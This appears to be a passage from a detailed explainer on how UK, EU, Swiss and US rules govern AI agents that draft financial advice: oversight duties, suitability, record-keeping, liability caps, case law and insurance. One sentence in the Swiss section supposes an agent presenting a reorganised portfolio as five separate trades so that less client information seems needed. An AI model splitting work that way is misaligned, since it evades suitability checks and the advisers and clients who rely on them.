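Firms have asked to be told more clearly what counts as reasonable steps. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance would cover accountability for harm caused through AI and how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. In March the FCA committed to sharing examples of good and poor practice, which was less than the committee had asked for.

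### The FCA's examples of good practice

The FCA published those examples on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026), which includes 20 short case studies. The document creates no new requirements, and the FCA plans to update it as the technology changes. Mondaq calls the FCA's general position "mid-Atlantic". The regulator avoids detailed rules like those in the EU's AI Act, but it is arguably stricter than the US because it insists that existing duties apply to AI.

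Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the publication covers AI tools that staff use to support their decisions. It therefore applies to an agent that prepares advice at a wealth manager, even if clients never see the agent. This is true whether the firm built the agent, bought it or got it as a feature of another product.

Mondaq reports that the FCA regards a human in the loop as an important protection, but that firms relying on people to stop bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how they use it. Suppose advisers have corrected the same outdated tax rate in 35 plans this year. Those corrections don't prove that review works. If advisers catch 70% of such errors, the agent probably made about 50, and some 15 clients received a plan with the wrong rate. The firm should fix the source of the tax rate and go back to those 15 clients.

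It can only do this if someone counts the corrections. According to The Paypers, the FCA also said that firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. A plan that would have left a client unable to pay a tax bill, had the adviser not spotted the problem at the last moment, may well be a near-miss. The adviser may see this as a normal part of her job and correct the draft without telling anyone, so the firm needs to make reporting easy, perhaps with a button beside each figure she changes.

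Senior managers need to understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge its use, but they don't have to be experts in its technical detail. For an agent that prepares advice, this might mean knowing what the agent may leave off the shortlist, where it gets its tax rates and when it stops to ask a question. A manager who knows only that an adviser signs everything off would struggle to challenge how the agent is used.

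National Law Review reports that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The same might happen when an agent starts as a note-taker and a software update lets it compare funds.

Firms remain accountable for the AI they outsource, but some had accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. The FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to advance notice of changes to a model. Without it, a vendor could replace the model in June, and the firm would prepare the rest of the year's plans with a system it had never tested. A firm that gets two weeks' notice can run the new model on 20 old client files and compare its shortlists with the old model's.

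Firms also need a fallback in case the model becomes unavailable, which is part of what regulators call operational resilience. One firm in the FCA's examples had to redesign its product when the provider retired the underlying model. An adviser with 150 annual reviews has about six due in any fortnight. At three hours each, she could prepare them by hand in 18 hours, but only if she still knows how.

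Regulators also have a concern that no single firm can address. Mills points out that if many firms use the same model for investment recommendations, they may all steer clients towards the same funds and out of them at the same time. This pattern could go unnoticed even if every adviser reviewed her own plans carefully and each plan suited its client.

Smaller firms can use simpler controls, since the FCA accepts that no one approach fits everyone. A firm with three advisers could make one partner responsible for the agent instead of setting up a committee. It could also keep a list of errors and check a few plans in detail each month.

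### What a record has to show

A signature shows that an adviser approved a plan, but it shows little about how she decided. Mills writes that "a useful answer is not enough if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed." According to Freshfields, his review implies that firms should decide where they need human approval, what reviewers should see and how to record any challenges reviewers make, with stricter arrangements for decisions that are risky or hard to reverse.

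For the client with the $300,000 tax bill, a good record would contain the three original options, the assumption that 40% was the true cost of her shares, the document the figure came from, and the agent's guess about how long she would keep the shares. It would also show that the adviser asked for a fourth option and why she preferred it. Someone reading the file five years later could then tell whether the adviser accepted a wrong figure, corrected it or never saw it.

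The firm has to save all of this when the adviser makes the decision. It can't count on running the agent again later, because the model may answer the same request differently, or the provider may have withdrawn it.

A record of disagreement can bias the adviser's decision if the software requires a written reason only for rejecting the agent's first choice. Rejecting then takes more work than accepting, so a busy adviser will tend to accept. Asking for one sentence in both cases would remove this bias. It would add perhaps two minutes per client, or five hours a year for 150 clients, and some advisers would no doubt paste in the same sentence every time.

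### The European Union

EU law concentrates on what a firm must know before it recommends anything. Kurz and colleagues set out the main provisions as they stood on 30 September 2026. Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios to obtain the necessary information about the client. The more detailed Delegated Regulation 2017/565 forbids the firm from recommending anything without that information (Article 54(8)). In Germany and Austria, the information includes how much the client can afford to lose and how much risk the client is willing to take.

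The rule covers portfolio management as well as advice, so it protects clients with discretionary mandates. A manager who approves an agent's proposal without asking the client still has to know enough about the client to judge whether the proposal is suitable.

Under Article 54(1), a firm that uses an automated system to assess suitability remains responsible for the assessment. A German adviser's firm therefore can't answer a complaint by blaming its agent or the vendor, even if it can later recover money from the vendor.

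The entrepreneur with €4 million from the sale of her business tests the rule on missing information. Her adviser knows that she may owe a payment within the year, but not how much. If the amount is necessary information, the adviser can't recommend any of the three portfolios until it is known. On a plain reading, the agent may keep researching in the meantime, since an internal draft isn't a recommendation to the client. The firm might also argue that it doesn't need the exact amount if the €2 million that portfolio C keeps available would cover the largest possible payment. Either way, the firm has to decide in advance which facts each service requires.

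Ordinary software can enforce part of this rule by withholding the recommendation while any required fact is marked "not asked", but it can't detect a pension the client forgot to mention.

Under guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, firms should also document and test the algorithm itself, control changes to it and have someone sign it off internally. One person therefore approves the system before anyone uses it, and another reviews the plans it produces. A mistake in the approval, such as missing a bias towards one fund company, can affect every client, and the person reviewing the plans may be unable to see it.

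ESMA's guidance also covers comparing the costs of equivalent products. If an agent recommends a fund that charges 0.5% a year over one that tracks the same index for 0.1%, a client investing €200,000 pays an extra €800 a year. The firm should have a reason for recommending the more expensive fund. A check that compared only funds would not show whether the client was paying for a more expensive level of service than they needed.

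### Switzerland

Swiss law treats the same lack of information differently. The Financial Services Act also requires a provider to seek the information that a service needs. But if that information isn't enough to assess whether the service is suitable, Article 14(1) requires the provider to tell the client so before providing the service. The article doesn't itself forbid the service, although the mandate and other legal duties still apply.

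| | Germany or Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser doesn't know how much the entrepreneur owes, and the firm needs the amount to judge suitability | The firm must not recommend a portfolio | The firm must first tell her that it can't assess suitability |
| What protects her | She gets no recommendation until the firm has the facts | She gets a warning, and can supply the amount or go ahead |
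| How the protection could fail | The firm decides too readily that the amount isn't necessary | She doesn't read the warning or understand what it means |

The Swiss approach accommodates a client who has good reasons to keep a debt private and is willing to bear the risk, but it depends on how well she understands the warning. An agent could draft a clear warning that names the missing fact and gives an example of the harm: "We don't know how much you owe. If it is more than €1.2 million, portfolio B may not leave you enough cash." It could just as easily put a standard sentence near the end of a long document, where she might miss it.

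Kurz and colleagues made their software stop whenever a required fact was missing, in all three countries. They call this a conservative design choice because it is stricter than the Swiss provision. A firm with clients in several countries can test a single rule more easily, but this rule blocks Swiss clients who would have read the warning and chosen to continue.

The facts that a Swiss provider needs also depend on the kind of advice. If a client asks about a single transaction, such as whether to buy a certain bond fund, the provider must assess only her knowledge and experience of such investments. If the advice takes her whole portfolio into account, the provider must also assess her finances and objectives. An agent could blur this distinction by presenting a reorganised portfolio as five separate trades, each of which seems to need less information than the whole plan. The adviser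 should therefore decide which service the client is getting before the agent starts work. A circular from the Swiss regulator FINMA, which took effect in January 2025, addresses how providers classify their services.

More than one country's rules can apply to the same client. If a firm in Zurich advises someone in Munich, which rules apply depends on the firm's authorisation, the type of client and who first asked for the service. An agent that reads only the client's postal address can't work this out. The firm has to give it the country and the type of service as fixed inputs, which may have to come from a lawyer.

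Data protection law also limits what an agent may use. A letter about a client's illness may help an agent estimate how long her money has to last, but the firm needs a lawful ground for processing it. Kurz and colleagues treat the client's willingness to share a fact, the quality of the evidence for it and the firm's right to process it as separate decisions. A firm that connects an agent to an entire client archive has in effect decided that it has the right to process every document in it.

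### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Most of the duties in the table fall on firms. The right-hand column shows what each duty means for the people who check an agent's work.

| Rule or guidance | What the firm must or should do | What this means for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty | Act to deliver good outcomes, fair value and informed decisions | Check the price and the explanation as well as the investments |
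| UK Senior Managers Regime | Have a named manager who takes reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Be able to challenge the agent's output effectively |
| FCA's good practice (not binding) | Settle governance before deployment, and define when staff should escalate a problem | Exercise meaningful oversight, and don't treat it as box-ticking |
| EU suitability rules | Obtain the necessary information and keep responsibility for automated assessments | Hold back the recommendation while a necessary fact is missing |
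| ESMA's guidance | Document, test and control changes to the algorithm | Sign off the system, and question more expensive equivalents |
| Swiss Financial Services Act | Seek the information that the service needs | Make sure the client gets a warning if the firm can't assess suitability |

None of these sets a measurable standard for adequate review, such as a minimum time per plan or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The term "meaningful oversight" rules out approving every plan unread, but it is little help in judging an adviser who reads each plan for ten minutes and misses half the errors.

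A minimum review time would be easy to enforce but nearly as easy to evade, since an adviser could leave a plan open while she answers email. A required catch rate would measure whether advisers find errors, but it would be unreliable for individuals. Suppose each adviser had to catch at least 14 of 20 planted errors a year. An adviser who catches 60% of errors on average would still pass about a quarter of the time, while one who catches 80% would fail about 9% of the time. If a firm with ten advisers had to catch 140 of 200, each kind of wrong result would occur less than 1% of the time. A required catch rate would therefore be much fairer to firms than to individual advisers, and firms already carry most of the responsibility under these rules.

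## Who bears the loss when a prepared plan harms the client?

Regulators can punish a firm for poor oversight, but a client who has lost money mainly wants it back. Suppose a client has $500,000 in shares, and her file records that she must pay $500,000 for a house in four months. Her adviser has an AI agent review the portfolio. The agent overlooks the house payment and proposes keeping the money in shares, and the adviser approves the plan. Her shares then fall 20%, leaving her $100,000 short when the payment is due.

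In the simplest outcome, the firm pays the client the missing $100,000 and claims it back from the vendor that supplied the agent. The vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, which are $60,000, so the firm loses the other $40,000. The client's claim against the firm or the firm's claim against the vendor could also fail, wholly or partly.

If shares had risen 20% instead, the client would have had $600,000 and no loss to claim for, even though the agent and the adviser would have made the same mistakes. A firm that counts only complaints will therefore underestimate how often its agent misses a payment.

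### The client's claim against the firm

The client's most obvious claim is negligence. She has to show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that the firm or its adviser was careless, and that this caused her loss. A firm that advises a client owes her such a duty, so the dispute would mostly be about the other two points.

Under English law, a professional has taken reasonable care if she did what a reasonable body of her profession would also do, as Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains. Few advisers would defend keeping a house payment in shares for four months, but this adviser might say that her colleagues also rely on the agent's summary of a file. Guidance from a professional body could help decide whether that is acceptable. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has published guidance on using AI, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026)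 expects such guidance to frame how courts assess professionals.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) is the fullest account of how English law might treat such cases. The statement covers unintended harm. It doesn't bind judges, though Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive. The taskforce warns that professionals could also be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. An adviser who reads a long file herself and misses the house payment might one day face that argument.

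The client must then show what would have happened if the adviser had been careful. If a careful adviser would have moved everything into cash, the mistake cost her $100,000. If she had other savings and a careful adviser would have left $100,000 in shares, she would have lost $20,000 anyway, and the mistake cost her $80,000. She doesn't have to explain why the agent missed the payment, which the taskforce accepts can be hard to answer when an AI system is opaque.

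This test can fail when several mistakes combine. Suppose a client has a $100,000 reserve, and three separate tools each overstate her cash by $60,000. One error would do no harm, but any two would leave her short. Each supplier could therefore say that she would have run out of money even without its error. English law makes an exception for some cases like this, where it may be enough that each careless party "materially contributed to the damage". Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why the exception couldn't apply to AI.

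The client can claim against the firm as well as the adviser, because an employer can be liable for an employee's careless use of AI, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. She may also have a claim under her contract with the firm. If the firm promised only reasonable care, the contract claim adds little to a negligence claim. But if it promised to hold cash for any payment she reports, she only has to show that she reported the payment and the firm didn't hold the cash.

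Breach of fiduciary duty would be harder to prove. A fiduciary must put the client's interests before her own, and overlooking a payment is careless rather than disloyal. The claim would be stronger if the firm earned 1% a year on shares and nothing on cash, and had told the agent to count that income as a benefit when preparing plans. Keeping the $500,000 in shares for four months would then have earned the firm about $1,667. Some legal systems also include care in an adviser's fiduciary duty, so a client there could claim a breach without proving a conflict of interest.

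### Courts, arbitrators and ombudsmen

A good claim isn't much use if it costs more to bring than it is worth. Suppose going to court would cost the client $30,000 that she can't recover, and she has a 70% chance of winning. If the plan lost her $100,000, suing would leave her $40,000 better off on average. If it lost her $10,000, suing would leave her $23,000 worse off on average, so she would need a cheaper way to bring the claim.

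The client's contract may require her to use arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute. This can be quicker than going to court, but if the decision stays confidential, other clients with the same agent won't learn from it. In the UK, she can instead take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

Mills found that AI already helps consumers structure their complaints, but also fills some of them with irrelevant legal arguments, which puts extra strain on the ombudsman. A good complaint about the house payment could be very short, containing only the page of the file that records the payment, the plan that leaves it out, and the client's balance on the day.

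### Can the firm blame the agent?

Few cases about liability for AI had reached the courts by July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). One of the decisions closest to this situation is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal about an airline ticket. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the airline's website, they could not apply after travelling.

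Air Canada argued it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the price with the reduced fare.

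The decision has limited weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. It also involved a customer who had used the chatbot directly, whereas in the house-payment case a professional came between the agent and the client. The firm can hardly disown a plan that its adviser approved. The adviser also shouldn't rely on the tribunal's view on double-checking, because her client pays her partly to check.

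California has ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) cites cases of children whom AI had coaxed into self-harm as a reason for the law, but the law's wording covers any kind of harm.

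AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, and Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was at fault. A Californian vendor could therefore argue that the adviser was at fault for the loss because she approved the plan. The firm could try to argue that the fall in shares was unforeseeable, but that risk is the main reason not to keep a house payment in shares.

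The UK taskforce reaches a similar result from general principles. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't be liable, and no one can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. The client must find a person or company at fault. But Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce thinks developers and deployers are highly likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Deka Chambers reports that the statement compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose limited autonomy usually doesn't break the link between an adult's carelessness and the resulting harm.

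US law might develop differently. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend an employer's liability for its staff to AI agents that act on behalf of their users. The client could then base a claim on the agent's mistake, even if the adviser had been careful. A court would first have to decide what counts as carelessness in software, perhaps by asking whether a competent human assistant would have found the payment.

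### The vendor's cap

Once the firm has paid the client, its claim against the vendor depends mainly on their contract. If the vendor promised that the agent would report every payment recorded in a file, the firm has a strong case. If the vendor promised only access to the software and told the firm to check all output, the firm may bear the whole $100,000.

The vendor will probably say that the adviser should have caught the error. Suppose the loss is $100,000, the contract caps the vendor's liability at $60,000, and the two sides agree that each was half to blame. If they halve the loss first and then apply the cap, the vendor pays $50,000 and the firm loses $50,000. If they apply the cap first and then halve the result, the vendor pays $30,000 and the firm loses $70,000. The order depends on a clause that nobody may have read closely when the firm bought the agent.

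The cap is a much bigger problem when one fault affects many clients. Ten human assistants are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week, but an agent could misread the same kind of document for ten clients. If each client loses $100,000, the firm owes $1 million. With a cap of $60,000 per claim, the firm would have to pay $400,000 of that itself, but with a cap of $60,000 per year, it would have to pay $940,000.

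A higher cap may be worth paying for. If the vendor would raise its yearly cap to $500,000 for an extra $5,000 a year, and the firm estimates a 2% annual chance of such a $1 million loss, the extra cover is worth $8,800 a year on average. The firm should also check that the vendor could pay, since a small start-up may be unable to cover a large claim.

The client never agreed to the cap, so it wouldn't limit a claim she made directly against the vendor. But courts are generally cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties who never dealt with each other. A claim against the company that developed the underlying model would be even harder. Freshfields reports that the taskforce considers developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models.

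### Three changes to the facts

Small changes to the story can move the whole loss from one party to another. The table assumes that every justified claim succeeds in full and leaves out legal costs and insurance.

| What happened | Client loses | Firm loses | Vendor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent missed a recorded payment and the adviser approved the plan | $0 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| The client hid the payment when the adviser asked about it | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
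| The adviser saw a clear warning and overrode it without a good reason | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The client used a general-purpose chatbot without an adviser | Probably $100,000 | Not involved | Probably $0 |

*If the client hid the payment*, much depends on whether the adviser asked about it. If the adviser asked whether any large payments were coming up, and the client said no to keep the house secret from her family, neither the adviser nor the agent has done anything wrong. If the adviser never asked, the adviser and the client both contributed to the loss, and a court can reduce the damages to reflect the client's share. If that share were 60%, the client would receive $40,000. Mishcon de Reya gives the taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI's driving route despite knowing that it leads through avoidable hazards. That person's damages would probably be reduced.

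If the adviser overrode a warning, the firm has little claim against the vendor, because the agent flagged the problem. The client's case gets stronger, because the firm can no longer say that the adviser didn't know. But an override can be reasonable. For example, if the warning was about a possible shortfall and the client had told the adviser that her brother would lend her the money to cover it, a one-line note of that conversation could defeat her claim. The firm might also be able to argue that the override was understandable if the vendor's software put 40 warnings on every plan and 39 of them were trivial.

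*If the client used an agent without an adviser*, who bears the loss depends partly on who offered the agent. A regulated firm that offers one on its website is in much the same position as Air Canada. According to Freshfields, the taskforce considers liability for a false statement more likely when a company presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't usually speak for a financial firm, and the client knew about her house payment, so she would probably bear the loss. She would have a better argument if she had told the chatbot about the payment and it had still recommended shares.

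These two settings are getting harder to tell apart. Some financial firms now offer their services inside ChatGPT, and Mills warns that a customer may not know whether the financial firm, the model provider, the platform or an agent is responsible. In the survey for his review, 67% of people were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong.

### When nobody was careless

The client could also lose money even if everyone took reasonable care. Suppose only one scanned letter in 600 pages mentions the house. The firm tested the agent on 200 old files, and it missed a payment in only one. The adviser asks the client about upcoming payments, and she replies, "It's all in the file." The agent reports that nothing is due, a sample check of the letters finds nothing either, and the adviser approves the plan.

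Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses the medical version of this problem, in which a doctor reasonably uses AI but gets a wrong answer that harms the patient. It calls this the more difficult scenario. Where no one is at fault, the taskforce's general answer is that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which in financial advice means on the client.

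Hospitals are an exception because they owe patients a *non-delegable duty*, which they can't pass on to a supplier. An NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought, even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The trust could claim a contribution from the tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* names as the likely route.

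It is uncertain whether courts would extend this duty to financial advice. The taskforce's examples, hospitals and employers, concern people's physical safety, and advisers have traditionally promised care rather than a result. There is still a good case for making the firm pay, because it chose and tested the agent and can spread rare losses over all its clients. If one plan in 10,000 led to a $100,000 loss without anyone's fault, covering such losses would add $10 to the cost of each plan. Otherwise, the client in the house-payment case would have to find $100,000 herself.

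### Why product liability doesn't cover the missing $100,000

Product liability seems to avoid the problem of fault, because even a careful manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

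But the directive doesn't cover the client's loss. Article 6 lists the only damage it covers: death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive's introduction adds that "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability. A fall in the value of shares is a pure economic loss, because the shares themselves haven't been damaged as property.

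The client could claim for some related harm. If an agent on her own laptop destroyed her family's records and she paid $2,000 to restore them, the directive could cover the $2,000. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so if a defective agent's mistake made her ill, she might recover treatment costs and lost wages, but still not the $100,000. She would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, which is an awkward test for software that drafts financial plans.

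The exclusion of purely financial losses matters because the directive otherwise protects consumers well. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a $60,000 cap would have no effect. It also can't pay less because someone else, such as an adviser, contributed to the harm. For purely financial losses, EU clients must rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place.

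The UK's own strict liability rules probably wouldn't help her either. Freshfields reports that the taskforce expects them to apply to AI mainly when it is part of a physical product, although the Law Commission is reviewing how they should apply to software.

### What the logs can prove

The outcome of most of these disputes depends on what the agent showed the adviser and what she did with it. Suppose the log shows that she opened a 12-page plan at 14:02 and approved it at 14:04. The client's lawyer will say that nobody can check such a plan in two minutes. The adviser may have spent an hour reading a printed copy the day before, but she would need evidence, such as notes in the margin.

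A log can also help the adviser. Suppose it shows that she asked the agent whether the client had any payments due that year, and it answered, "None recorded." This is good evidence for the firm against the vendor, but it is less useful against the client, because the payment was in the firm's own file.

The adviser and her employer may have conflicting interests in the log of her approvals. If it shows that she had 30 plans to approve on the afternoon she approved the harmful one, it supports her argument that the workload was unreasonable and helps the client show that the firm was careless. An adviser who faces disciplinary action may therefore need her own lawyer and her own access to the records.

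Missing records can hurt the case of whoever should have kept them. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada was best placed to prove the correct reduced fare but gave no evidence of it, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. The airline also relied on its contract terms without providing a copy, and the tribunal rejected that defence. A firm that relies on a warning to a client should be able to produce the exact wording the client saw.

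The vendor may hold the most detailed logs, and it has its own interests to protect. If it deletes them after 12 months and the client complains after 18, the firm can prove that its adviser approved the plan but not what the agent had told the adviser. The firm can avoid this by getting the right to a copy of the logs when it signs the contract with the vendor.

### The adviser as a "moral crumple zone"

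In *AI Liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila (2023) asks a similar question about HR: who should compensate someone who suffers discrimination from a decision-making tool that an HR professional was supervising? It could be the professional, the company that bought the tool or the developer. The professional is the easiest to blame because she is closest to the decision.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a person with little control may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

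The adviser in the house-payment case could fit this description. Suppose the firm allows her ten minutes per plan, and the agent's summary has no section for upcoming payments. She can refuse any plan, but she is unlikely to find this error, and experiments suggest that most reviewers in her position would miss many errors too. If the firm dismisses her and leaves the agent and the workload unchanged, the next adviser is likely to make the same mistake.

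The usual argument is that a licensed adviser is paid to take responsibility for the plan and can refuse to sign one she hasn't had time to check. If she could shift the blame to the agent, she would have less reason to check its work, and clients would get little for the extra cost of an adviser.

The reply is convincing when the adviser had the facts and the time to use them. If the house payment was on the first page of the file, she should have seen it, whatever the agent told her. The reply is much less convincing when the firm decided what she could see and how long she could look. The firm may pay her to take responsibility, but that doesn't give her enough time to check the plan.

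The reply also supports making the firm pay more than it supports blaming the adviser. The firm receives the client's fees, sets the workload and can change the agent, and it can absorb a $100,000 claim that might ruin an employee. If the firm pays, the client can get her money back without anyone deciding how much the adviser was to blame. The adviser's blame still matters for her job and licence, and a fair judgment of it would consider what a competent colleague could have found in the same ten minutes.

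### Insurance

Firms can insure against their professional mistakes. If the firm's policy covers everything above the first $10,000 of a claim, the insurer pays $90,000 of the client's $100,000 claim and can then pursue the vendor for up to $60,000. The firm's loss falls from $40,000 to at most $10,000.

An exclusion for any claim "arising from the use of AI" could undo this, because the insurer may refuse to pay on the grounds that the agent missed the house payment. The firm would say that its adviser failed to read the file, an ordinary professional mistake. Both descriptions are true, so the outcome would depend on the exclusion's exact wording and how a court reads it. If the insurer won, the firm would again lose $40,000, or the full $100,000 if the vendor didn't pay either.

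A narrower exclusion might apply only to actions an AI takes without human approval. The house-payment claim would remain covered because the adviser approved the plan, and the firm could use the approval log to prove it. But if the firm later changed a setting to let the agent trade without approval, it could lose cover for those trades.

When one fault harms ten clients, how much the firm pays also depends on how the policy defines a single event. If the insurer treats the ten claims separately, the firm pays the first $10,000 of each, or $100,000 in total. If it treats them as one event, the firm pays $10,000 once, but a limit of $500,000 per event would leave about half of the $1 million loss uninsured. Before anything goes wrong, a firm can describe the house-payment case to its insurer and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would pay.
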